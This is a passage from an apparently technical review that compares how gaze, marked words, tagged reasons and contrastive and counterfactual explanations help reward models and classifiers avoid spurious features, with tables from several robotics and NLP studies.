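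Pointing is more useful when the spurious feature is away from the relevant one. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. It then trained networks to imitate the players while matching each network's internal activity to where the player had looked. In some of the games, it added an on-screen indicator of the player's previous action. A network trained only to imitate can learn to rely on this indicator and repeat the last action, but the players had no reason to look at it. GABRIL's improvement over plain imitation was 179% larger than the next best method's in the Atari games and 76% larger in driving. Providing gaze data also takes the overseer almost no effort, although these networks learned to copy actions, not to score outcomes.

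*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reports less clear results for medical images. The researchers trained image models to disregard everything outside a region that contained the relevant evidence. This worked on artificial images with a misleading box in one corner, and models whose saliency matched the region better also classified better. The results were different for chest X-rays. The researchers arranged the training data so that the direction from which the X-ray was taken usually predicted pneumonia, then reversed the relationship for the test. They measured performance on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

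| Training method | Test performance | Overlap between saliency and the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the marks | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Same internal response when everything outside the region is scrambled | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the difference between the two classes' saliency outside the region | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty on overall saliency outside the region | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The method that helped most made the overlap slightly worse, and the one with the best overlap performed at chance. Viviano and colleagues point out that none of these methods is guaranteed to remove misleading features inside the marked region. Their results are a reason for caution about Karalus's annotation loss, which is closely related to the two saliency penalties.

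Training can change a model's map of important words without much changing what the model relies on. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a text model on film reviews to direct its attention, an internal weighting of words, to the words people had marked. The match between attention and marks rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100, but most other measures of which words influenced the model barely changed. One based on gradients went from 50.7 to 50.6.

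Marked words improve accuracy on some tasks but not others. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, found that marks can help on unfamiliar kinds of data even when people mark only a few examples. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested four small language models on 14 versions of six text tasks. Marks raised the average score in only six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. The clearest gain was for a model called BERT, whose score rose by 14% when it had to recognise arguments about topics missing from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Two of the other models gained nothing from marks on either set of topics. All four models had at most 160 million parameters, so they are poor guides to how current systems behave.

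### Ticking a reason

A reason given in words can supply information that a mark lacks. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people watched pairs of clips in which a simulated off-road robot drove around obstacles to a goal. They picked the better clip and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The dataset had 350 comparisons, a tenth of which were set aside for validation. A small network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The robot then trained on the task's own reward plus the learned human reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2.

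In the paper's first result, the robot's success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. But the robot with the 67.5% rate was trained with no human reward, so the rise can't show what the tags contributed. To measure their contribution, Nayak and colleagues trained four versions of the reward model. Two included a penalty that keeps scores small and stops them from jumping between time steps. This penalty uses no information from the overseer. Three judges also compared the resulting paths without knowing which version had produced them.

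| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Judges' preference, weight 0.1 | Judges' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons, tags and penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

This design does isolate the effect of adding the tags, which depends on whether the penalty is also used. Without the penalty, tags raised success by 6.6 and 3.3 points and greatly improved the judges' opinion. With the penalty, they raised success by 3.3 points at the lower weight, lowered it by 8.4 points at the higher weight, and slightly worsened the judges' opinion. The penalty alone improved both measures more than the tags alone did.

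So the tags may have helped partly by steadying a network trained on little data, an effect the penalty has even without any reasons. Training a version on shuffled tags would test this, because it would keep the extra prediction task but remove the information. Nayak and colleagues report no such version. The evaluation is also small, at 30 test drives per method. The 77.5% in the first result matches none of the four versions at the same weight.

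One measure provides evidence that the content of the tags mattered. Adding the tags increased the robot's distance from obstacles in all four cases, as one would expect if the model had learned something from "safe clearance". However, two of the increases were smaller than the variation between runs.

The network's design may explain why the effect is weak. Scores and tags come from separate outputs that share only an early layer. That layer has to represent smoothness to predict the tag, but the score doesn't have to depend on it. Hwang and colleagues, whose box example opened this report, link the score directly to the stated reason. They train the part of the score that corresponds to that reason to account for the choice. Some of the tags are also comparative. A path is "shorter" only relative to another path, yet the network must predict that tag from the chosen clip alone.

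### True reasons that did not decide the choice

Tying the reason to the choice creates a problem when the reason is true but did not decide between the options. Suppose both boxes are equally large, and the overseer takes the red one "because it is large". Size did matter, since a small box would have been useless. But a learner that must attribute the choice to size has to treat some difference between the boxes as size, and they differ only in colour. Mentioning shared features helped when the overseer needed a lid, but here it teaches the learner to mistake colour for size.

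A defender of factual explanations can reply that the learner should check whether the boxes differ in size. If they don't, the learner can accept that large boxes are good and leave the choice itself unexplained. This check is harder with two polite written answers, one perhaps slightly more polite than the other. "Because it is polite" could then be the reason for the choice or only a minimum requirement. Pragmatic feature preferences resolve this ambiguity by having people name the relevant features and then compare the options on each.

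The learner must also decide how to treat features the overseer did not mention. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses an exhaustive reading, which treats anything the overseer leaves out as irrelevant. A person guides a robot arm carrying a mug and says what matters, for example "stay away from the laptop". A language model identifies which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to that sentence. Training then varies each of the other numbers and penalises the reward model if its score changes. An earlier method, which gave the sentence to the reward model as an extra input, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. The exhaustive reading was safe in these simulations because the sentences covered the features that mattered, but it would fail with an overseer who needs a lid and doesn't think to say so.

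People also leave out part of what they mean. "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or the person in the room. To resolve this, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also gave the language model the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points, and told it to infer a command that would explain why the demonstration departed from that path. The shortest path served as a foil, since it is roughly what the person would have shown the robot if nothing in the room had mattered. The model recovered the intended command 76% of the time. Of the numbers it then selected as relevant, 71% were, compared with 53% when it worked from the vague command and 79% when the command was clear.

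## The case for contrastive explanations

An overseer who has just chosen between two boxes can still see both. To explain the choice contrastively, they only have to say which visible differences mattered, as in "because this one is larger". The rejected box already serves as the foil, and the overseer doesn't need to describe everything a good box must have.

A contrastive explanation also addresses the question the choice left open, which is how much of the large red box's lead comes from size and how much from colour. A factual explanation such as "because it is large" misses this when both boxes are equally large. Lipton's difference condition rules out that answer, so a learner that uses a contrastive reason to interpret the choice is less likely to mistake colour for size.

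Contrastive explanations also make it easier to interpret what the overseer leaves out. Someone who says what matters about a single box leaves out hundreds of its properties, and most of the omissions mean nothing. But two boxes on a table may differ in only four or five ways. If the overseer looks at all of these differences and names size, the others probably didn't decide the choice.

### Asking which difference counted

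Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, brought this question into preference learning. People watched two simulated drives, chose one and named the feature most responsible for their preference, such as speed or distance from other cars. The learner interpreted their answers with a formula much like Bradley and Terry's:

P(naming a feature) ∝ exp(k × weight of the feature × size of the difference in it)

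Here k is how reliably people identify the right feature. People are likely to name a feature if they care about it and the two drives differ a lot in it. Ten students compared 20 pairs of drives with the feature question and 20 without. In new scenes, they preferred the car that had learned from the feature answers in 74% of cases. In a small pilot, people also chose between the drives more reliably when they had to name a feature, perhaps because the program then picked pairs that differed in only a few ways.

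Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask about more than one feature. Their setting is the mushroom task that Sumers and colleagues used, now with six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. After choosing between two mushrooms, a person also says whose colour they prefer, whose smell, and so on. The reward model learns from both kinds of answer:

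total loss = ½ × loss on whole mushrooms + ½ × loss on single features

Both losses use the Bradley-Terry formula, and weighting them equally worked best. Comparisons of single features can also identify an overseer who chose the large red box despite its colour, because that overseer would say they prefer the blue box's colour. The explanation "because it is larger" would not show this preference.

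### Learning from what people leave out

Comparing every feature is tedious, so Peng and colleagues also let people describe the important features in their own words. The researchers then treat each description as a complete list of the important features, as Masked IRL does, and use it to make new training data.

In their example, mushroom A has the feature values (0, 1) and mushroom B has (10, 2). The overseer prefers A and says that the first feature, perhaps poison content, decided it. The program then swaps the values of the other feature, which could be height, and adds a training pair in which (0, 2) is still preferred to (10, 1).

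To see what the new pair contributes, let p be the points per unit of poison and h the points per unit of height. The preferred mushroom's lead is then

- original pair: −10p − h
- swapped pair: −10p + h

A candidate objective that counts only height (p = 0, h = −1) fits the original choice because it scores A one point higher, but in the swapped pair it scores the preferred mushroom one point lower. A candidate that counts only poison (p = −1, h = 0) scores the preferred mushroom ten points higher in both pairs. Any nonzero h increases the preferred mushroom's lead in one pair and reduces it by the same amount in the other, so the best fit to both pairs has h = 0.

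This conclusion goes beyond what the overseer said. Someone who minds poison a lot and height a little would make the same choice in both pairs, and would truthfully say that poison decided it. Training on the swapped pair still pushes the estimate of their concern about height towards zero.

A single sentence can produce a lot of data this way. If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the overseer names one, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five. All 31 new pairs depend on the same assumption about the features the overseer didn't name.

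Peng and colleagues distinguish two readings of that assumption. On the broad reading, an unmentioned feature is irrelevant in general, so the program can give it any possible value in either mushroom. On the narrow reading, it is irrelevant only in this comparison and for these values, so the program can swap only the values it has seen. They chose the narrow reading because it is more cautious.

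The difference matters for an overseer who needs a lid. If both boxes have lids, swapping the lids changes nothing, so the narrow reading does no harm. The broad reading would allow the program to invent a large box without a lid and a small box with one, then record that the overseer prefers the large one. The narrow reading can still cause errors, because the reward models here are linear and apply what they learn about a numerical feature from a small difference to a large one. An overseer may ignore a price difference of one pound but care about a difference of a hundred.

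### Accuracy and effort

Peng and colleagues first tested the method with simulated overseers who answered perfectly. The score depended on one, three or all six of the mushroom features, depending on the test. Comparing single features and swapping unmentioned ones each helped the reward model identify the best mushroom from fewer examples, and combining them helped most. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, because an exhaustive reading could then rule out the other five.

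A second test described each flight by eight features and used explanations that real people had written for an earlier study. The language model GPT-4 converted each explanation into a list of relevant features. The combined method again learned faster than comparisons alone. However, some explanations state general likes and dislikes about airlines and stops, so they resemble Sumers and colleagues' descriptions more than reasons for taking one flight rather than another.

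To study effort, Peng and colleagues divided 36 people into three groups of 12 and asked each person 30 questions about mushrooms. The table compares two of the groups with the third, whose members only picked the better mushroom. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of question had no effect.

| Additional task | Difficulty of describing preferences | Frustration | Time |
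|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the mushrooms on each feature | Higher (p = 0.02) | Higher (p = 0.01) | Longer (p = 0.03) |
| Also describe the important features in words | No significant difference (p = 0.43) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

The richer feedback improved learning in the reward models trained on these answers, the same pattern as in the simulations. People who could describe what mattered did not report a noticeably greater burden, but with groups of 12, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort. The participants also used scoring rules the researchers gave them, so they didn't have to work out why they liked a mushroom. The study shows that people can report a rule they already know with little effort.

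The method also needs a list of features and a way to swap them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping is hard in text, where nobody can simply move the toxicity of one answer into another. Some preferences may not break down into features. A person may prefer a football to a basketball without separate preferences about bounciness, colour or size.

### Tying the score to the reason

Hwang and colleagues, who devised the example of the red and blue boxes, do without a list of features. Their method, ReCouPLe, accepts a reason as an ordinary sentence. A language model turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Sentences with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The language model does the same for the task description, such as "pick up the larger cube". A second network, the only part that changes during training,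 turns each behaviour of the robot into a vector of the same length. The score is the dot product of the behaviour and the task, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

score = behaviour · task

ReCouPLe then splits the behaviour's vector in two:

reason part = ((behaviour · reason) / (reason · reason)) × reason

remainder = behaviour − reason part

The reason part is a projection, like the shadow one arrow casts on the line of another. The dot product of each part with the task gives a score, and the two scores add up to the total.

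A simplified case with two numbers per vector shows why this helps. The reason "the cube is larger" is (1, 0) and the task is (1, 1). One network represents handling the large red cube as (3, 0), while another represents it as (0, 3). Both represent handling the small blue cube as (0, 0), so each gives the large red cube a three-point lead and they predict the overseer's choice equally well. But the first network's lead comes entirely from the reason part of the task, while the second's comes entirely from the remainder.

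Training adds up three losses:

- The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the reason part alone. The first network gives the overseer's choice a probability of 95%, and the second gives it only 50%.
- The loss on the remainder has a strict and a loose version. The strict version squares the difference between the two remainders' scores, so the penalty is zero for the first network and nine for the second. The loose version only encourages the reason part's lead to exceed the remainder's, and adds the ordinary loss on the total score.
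- A final loss limits the reason part's share of the total score. Without it, the remainder could shrink to nothing and lose information that the task requires.

A network that represents handling the large red cube as (3, 2) does fairly well under the loose version but receives a penalty of four under the strict one. The strict version is therefore another way to train on an exhaustive reading, because it treats the choice as evidence that only the stated reason made one behaviour better than the other.

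### When the colours change places

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on their cube tasks, where the robot arm should handle the larger cube. For each task, a program made 1,000 comparisons between behaviours and always gave the reason that the cube was larger. During training, the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair correctly in the test, with numerical descriptions of the scene as input.

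| Training | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, with reasons as an additional prediction | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (loose) | 63.3% | 80.7% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (strict) | 82.0% | 94.0% |

The rise in picking from 54% to 82% combines the effects of reasons and a second task. The second task alone accounts for six points, which leaves 22 for the strict method.

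The methods in the last three rows of the table all received the same reasons, but two of them gained almost nothing. One of those two is a baseline that Hwang and colleagues adapted from Peng and colleagues' method. It trains the network to rank the preferred behaviour higher in the direction of the reason, but doesn't stop it from basing the score on something else. How the learner used a reason therefore mattered as much as having one.

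Nearly all of ReCouPLe's improvement came from the constraint on the remainder, which treats what the overseer left unmentioned as irrelevant. Comparisons from both tasks without any reasons gave an average accuracy of 71% over the two tasks. ReCouPLe reached 87% with the constraint and 73% without it.

The reversed colours in training probably helped too. The network has to learn what "larger" looks like, and if the larger cube were always red, it could represent redness in that direction and still satisfy all three losses. This is harder when the same reason is given for a red cube in one task and a blue cube in another. All of the colour tests gave ReCouPLe at least two tasks with opposite colours, so they don't show that a reason can separate two features that always occur together in the training data.

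Adding two more tasks, pushing and pulling, reduced the advantage. In picking, the strict method reached 77.3%, compared with 70.7% for comparisons from all four tasks without reasons. In pulling, it did slightly worse, at 86.0% against 90.7%. The benefit was much larger with camera images, where a model is more likely to rely on colour. In the four-task picking test, accuracy was 53.3% without reasons, 80.7% when the model also predicted the reasons, and 96.0% with the strict method.

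ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of them, the strict method reached 78.3% in the two-task picking test. With reasons for every comparison, 200 comparisons per task gave 73.3%, better than the 69.3% from 2,000 comparisons without reasons. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%. But all these sentences made essentially the same point, so 250 of them gave the learner almost as much information as 1,000. An overseer with many different reasons might have to state a larger share of them.

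### When there are several reasons

Most overseers care about more than size. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran further tests in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks whose true scores are sums of several components, such as gripping an object and moving it towards a goal. For each comparison, a program calculated how much each component contributed to the preferred behaviour's lead. It then picked one component at random as the reason, favouring those that contributed more. The reasons were contrastive by design, because a component on which the two behaviours scored equally contributed nothing to the lead.

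In one experiment, the background colour was a spurious feature. In the pushing task, good behaviour always had a blue background and bad behaviour a grey one. The colours were reversed in the task where the robot had to push past a wall. The first task had four possible reasons and the second had five. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds.

| Training | Pushing | Pushing past a wall |
|---|---|---|
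| Comparisons from one task | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| ReCouPLe (strict) | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe (loose) | 79.3% | 90.0% |

Reasons helped a great deal, but this time the loose version did better than the strict one. A behaviour may win because of its grip, direction and speed, while the program's reason covers only the grip. The strict version then penalises the network for giving any credit to direction or speed. Someone using ReCouPLe therefore has to decide beforehand how complete the overseer's reasons are likely to be.

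Reasons also helped on a task the reward model had not seen. After training on three tasks, the model ranked 54.7% of pairs in the new task correctly without reasons, 66.3% with the strict version, and 62.7% with the loose version. On one of the training tasks, however, both versions lowered accuracy, from 89.3% to 84.3% and 82.3%.

A program, not a person, supplied all the reasons in these experiments. It had access to the true objective and could calculate what each component contributed. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. Their results show what a learner can gain from a well-informed explainer. The gains were smaller and less consistent in Nayak and colleagues' study, where people ticked their own reasons.

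### Predicting the explanation

The weak result from adding reasons as a prediction target contrasts with that of an earlier experiment. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects. In training, the same object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture.

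Some agents also had to predict a sentence explaining the situation or outcome. For any one agent, these sentences mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The agents received no explanations during the test, and the rewards were the same for all of them.

| Feature | Chose by this feature without explanations | Chose by it after explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
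| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn, but explanations let them learn to rely on a harder one. In Lampinen and colleagues' related odd-one-out tasks, predicting random sentences about other situations gave no benefit, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having to predict sentences. Giving agents the explanations as input, instead of having them predict the explanations, didn't help either.

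Predicting explanations may have worked better here than in the cube tests because the sentences varied. The odd object could be green in one episode and purple in another, so an agent had to recognise colours to predict the sentence. The reason given in the cube tests never changed, so a network could predict it without distinguishing size from colour.

Lampinen and colleagues also compared explanations given before and after a choice. Before the choice, agents received a sentence describing the object in front of them, much like a factual explanation without a verdict. Afterwards, they received a sentence stating whether the choice was right and why, for instance that the other objects were squares too. In the hardest task, agents had to change objects themselves to find out which feature earned the reward. They learned something when given only the sentences after the choice and nothing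 when given only those before it, but they did best with both. In the three-dimensional version of the basic task, the sentences before the choice were more useful. The sentences after the choice also contained a verdict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a contrast. As in ReCouPLe's tests, a program wrote all the sentences.

### When a language model names the difference

In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a language model supplies the contrast instead of a person. In the paper's method, ALGAE, a person first demonstrates a task. The language model compares the demonstration with the robot's best attempt so far, names one feature that could explain the difference and writes code to measure it. The robot learns how much weight to give the feature and tries again. The cycle repeats until the attempt is close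 enough to the demonstration.

In one simulated test, a robot had to carry coffee to a new place without passing over a laptop. ALGAE scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best), compared with 0.53 when the language model listed the relevant features from a description of the task, without seeing the two paths. The advantage was smaller for most other features. Peng and colleagues note that ALGAE works only when the language model's assumptions match what the person wants. If someone takes a detour for an unusual reason, ALGAE might infer a more conventional one.

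### What both options share

The main objection to contrastive explanations is that they give no information about features the options share, such as the lid that an overseer needs. Basu and colleagues' formula multiplies a feature's weight by how much the options differ on that feature, so the weight of a shared feature has no effect on which answer is likely.

This causes problems only when the robot encounters a box without a lid, and a better choice of foil can then help. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to someone nearby. The robot detects which features the demonstrations left unclear. It then shows the person two paths that differ in those features and tells them which features to concentrate on. In simulations with few questions, starting from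 this diagnosis improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method of choosing questions. In a user study, the diagnosis and the instructions each improved the learned objective, and combining them improved it further.

The behaviours in a pair can be invented. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method that creates them by choosing values for their features, even if the result is physically impossible. The two behaviours in a pair differ in at most two features. The paper speculates that this limit makes the differences easier to judge.

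An overseer can also name a difference that doesn't appear in any available pair. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person watches one robot path and says something like "move farther from the stove". The learner builds a representation of the improved path and treats the comment as a preference for that path over the original. Similarly, someone shown a box without a lid could say that it should have one.

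Choosing pairs by their features works only if someone has thought of the right features. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, and a language model classifies which are irrelevant to the task. If lids are missing from the list or the language model classifies them as irrelevant, the robot is unlikely to ask about them.

Using the robot's own attempt as the foil, as in ALGAE, reduces this problem. A robot that hasn't learned to look for a lid may eventually choose a box without one. The missing lid is then a difference between what the robot did and what the overseer wants, so a contrastive explanation can mention it. But the robot has to make the mistake first, and the overseer has to notice it.

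## The case for counterfactual explanations

An overseer who says "Had it been small, I would not have wanted it" is judging a box that nobody has shown them. Counterfactual explanations are therefore especially useful when features always occur together. If every large box in the warehouse is red, no method of choosing questions can find a large blue one to ask about, but the overseer can still say whether they would want one.

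The table shows how likely each of three overseers would be to make the original choice and to reach each of two counterfactual verdicts, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Verdict | Three points for size | Three points for redness | Five for size, minus two for redness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the large red box over the small blue one | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| "I would still have chosen the large box if the colours had been swapped" | 95% | 5% | 99.9% |
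| "If both had been large, I would have chosen the blue one" | 50% | 5% | 88% |

The choice fits all three overseers equally well. The first counterfactual nearly rules out the one who only wants red. The second helps to distinguish the overseer who dislikes red from the one who doesn't care about colour, which the explanation "because it is larger" cannot do. An overseer can also say "I would have left it if it had had no lid", which reveals a preference that no comparison between two boxes with lids could.

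Counterfactual explanations also require the learner to assume less. In the mushroom experiments on pragmatic feature preferences, a program swapped the features people hadn't mentioned and assumed their verdict would stay the same. With a counterfactual explanation, the overseer states the verdict on the changed case.

### Adding counterfactuals to approval and disapproval

In TAMER, a person watches an agent and responds to its actions with approval (+1) or disapproval (−1). A network learns to predict this response for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted response. The agent receives no other reward and does not plan ahead, because TAMER assumes that the person has already considered the long-term consequences.

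Disapproval shows that an action was bad but not what would have been better. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, let the teacher add this information in one of two ways:

- A counterfactual action keeps the situation and changes the action, as in "turning left here would have been good".
- A counterfactual state keeps the action and changes the situation, as in "going forward would have been good if the goal had been in front of you".

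The network then learns from both the real case and the imagined one:

total loss = loss on the real case + loss on the imagined case + max(0, cos(real, imagined))

The first two terms measure how far the network's predictions are from the teacher's responses. In the third, "real" and "imagined" are the vectors that represent the two cases in the network's last hidden layer. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so this term pushes the network to represent the bad case and the good one differently until the vectors are at right angles.

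Karalus and Lindner tested the method on three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and walking to a randomly placed goal in a small grid world (MiniGrid). The teacher was a program that had already learned to solve each task by ordinary reinforcement learning. It rated the agent's actions and supplied counterfactuals with its negative ratings. To imitate human teachers, they also tried giving feedback less often and making some of it random. They scored each method by its average shortfall from perfect performance over all of training, so methods that learned faster scored better.

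Counterfactual actions improved on plain TAMER under all these conditions. Counterfactual states helped less, worked poorly in some environments and had trouble matching plain TAMER when some of the feedback was random. Karalus and Lindner suggest that an agent can use a counterfactual action as soon as it returns to the same situation, but may not know how to reach a counterfactual state. There are also far more possible states than actions, so a randomly chosen state is less likely to be useful.

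The counterfactuals in these tests described something better than what the agent had done. In a further test, the teacher described worse alternatives instead, which still sped up learning, but by less. In another, the teacher gave correct examples unrelated to the agent's current situation, and these helped less than either kind of counterfactual. Counterfactuals therefore don't help simply by adding more data. An example seems to help more when it concerns what the agent has just done. However, the researchers switched off the cosine term for the unrelated examples, since there was no meaningful contrast to enforce, so the difference could come from relevance, the extra term, or both.

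These results are about learning speed. The advantage was greatest early in training and shrank as all the methods approached the maximum score. None of the tasks contained a planted spurious feature, so the results don't show whether counterfactuals can settle an ambiguous objective. A counterfactual action is also close to an instruction, since it specifies what the agent should do but not why. Counterfactual states are more like the box example because they describe the conditions under which an action would be right, but they were less reliable than counterfactual actions. No people took part, and Karalus and Lindner leave open how people would give such feedback and how much effort it would take.

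### Editing a text until the verdict changes

People can also write out the imagined case in full. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked online workers to edit about 2,500 film reviews, making positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Each edit serves as a counterfactual explanation because it shows how the review could have read for the verdict to be different.

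The researchers then trained several models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For two of these models, the table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. One model simply weights the words that occur in a review, and the other is the language model BERT.

| Model and training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
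|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Word weights, with edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Training on the edits lowered each model's accuracy on familiar reviews by less than two points and raised it everywhere else. The word weights explain the gains by showing that, without the edits, the model treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data these words appear equally often under both verdicts and no longer predict either.

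A follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues' *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), accounts for this with a simple causal model. In terms of the boxes, suppose that some hidden factor, such as the maker, influences both size and colour, but only size affects the verdict. The learner measures size with a random error of variance n. If every effect in the model has strength one and every other source of variation has variance one, the best-fitting weights are

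weight on size = 3 / (3 + 2n)

weight on colour = n / (3 + 2n)

When size is measured perfectly (n = 0), it gets a weight of 1 and colour gets none. When the measurement is imperfect (n = 1), size gets 0.6 and colour gets 0.2, because colour helps the learner estimate size. An editor who changes the size but not the colour breaks the link between them, so colour no longer helps with the estimate and loses its weight, even if size is still measured poorly.

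The follow-up also tested whether people had found the right passages. Replacing the passages people had identified as decisive with random words lowered a model's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and almost 29 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other passages lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp reviews, as one would expect if those passages contained most of the spurious features.

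### Features that nobody edits

Later studies were less encouraging. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had also collected edits for a second task, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained the language model RoBERTa on 8,300 of these pairs, most of them edited. On sentences from other sources, it did no better than the same model trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and it did worse when the researchers added a phrase to the second sentence that contained "not" but didn't change the right answer. The edited data also had about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary data, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original. If editing a sentence takes about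 as long as writing a new one, as earlier work had found, there is little reason to pay for edits.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found an important cause. In their example, a picture caption about two children eating pizza entails the sentence "the two children are eating something". An editor can make the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children matters just as much, but it is the same in both versions, so the pair doesn't teach the model to use it. In general, such edits don't help a model distinguish a wanted feature that nobody edits from a spurious one.

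In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He prove that such partial editing can be worse than no editing. Under their assumptions, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the signal from all the wanted features. They then sorted the real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. After training on edits that only inserted words, it was more accurate on other insertions than a model trained on ordinary data (79.3% vs. 74.9%). But it was less accurate than that model on replaced words (67.8% vs. 75.2%) and on added or removed negations (55.0% vs. 69.3%).

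Including more types of edit improved accuracy on unfamiliar sentences even when the number of examples stayed the same. Adding more edits of the usual kinds did not help in the same way, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data worked better than edited data. The effect also depended on the model. The edits raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar sentences from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

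An overseer who only says "had it been small, I would not have wanted it" could mislead a learner about lids in the same way, since every box they accept or reject has one. The damage should be milder if the learner learns from comparisons. The models in these studies judged single texts, so a feature that appeared under both verdicts seemed useless. A comparison between two boxes with lids gives no evidence about lids either way. However, none of these studies trained a reward model.

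Language models can now write more varied edits than hurried workers do. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated rewrites that stay close to the original but change more of it. In some settings, training on these worked better than training on human edits. In *CREST* (2023), adding machine-written edits equal to 4% of the film reviews improved accuracy on all the unfamiliar datasets, and by more than human edits did. Accuracy on unfamiliar data began to fall when the proportion reached 85%, but recovered when the researchers used edits for the whole training set. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that, on one of its two datasets, machine-written counterfactuals generally made models more accurate on human-written test cases across several languages. More variety seems to help, but the gains depend on the task and the amount of added data.

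### When the overseer cannot imagine the case

Imagining a different case takes more work than describing the one at hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's workers spent about five minutes editing each film review to reverse its verdict. Two workers who edited the same review tended to change different parts of it. Their changes overlapped by 26% on average, falling from 42% for the shortest reviews to 16% for the longest. A long review offers many ways to reverse its verdict, so two different edits can both be right, but a single person's edit shows only some of what matters.

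A machine can do the imagining instead. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, consider a home robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs at the factory, then crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner may blame the coffee table. The method works as follows:

1. The owner demonstrates what the robot should have done.
2. A program changes features of the scene, such as the mug's material, and looks for the smallest change that would make the robot act as in the demonstration.
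3. The owner sees the failure next to the imagined success and says whether the changed feature should matter for the task.
4. If it should not, the program copies the demonstration with every possible value of that feature, and the robot trains on the copies.

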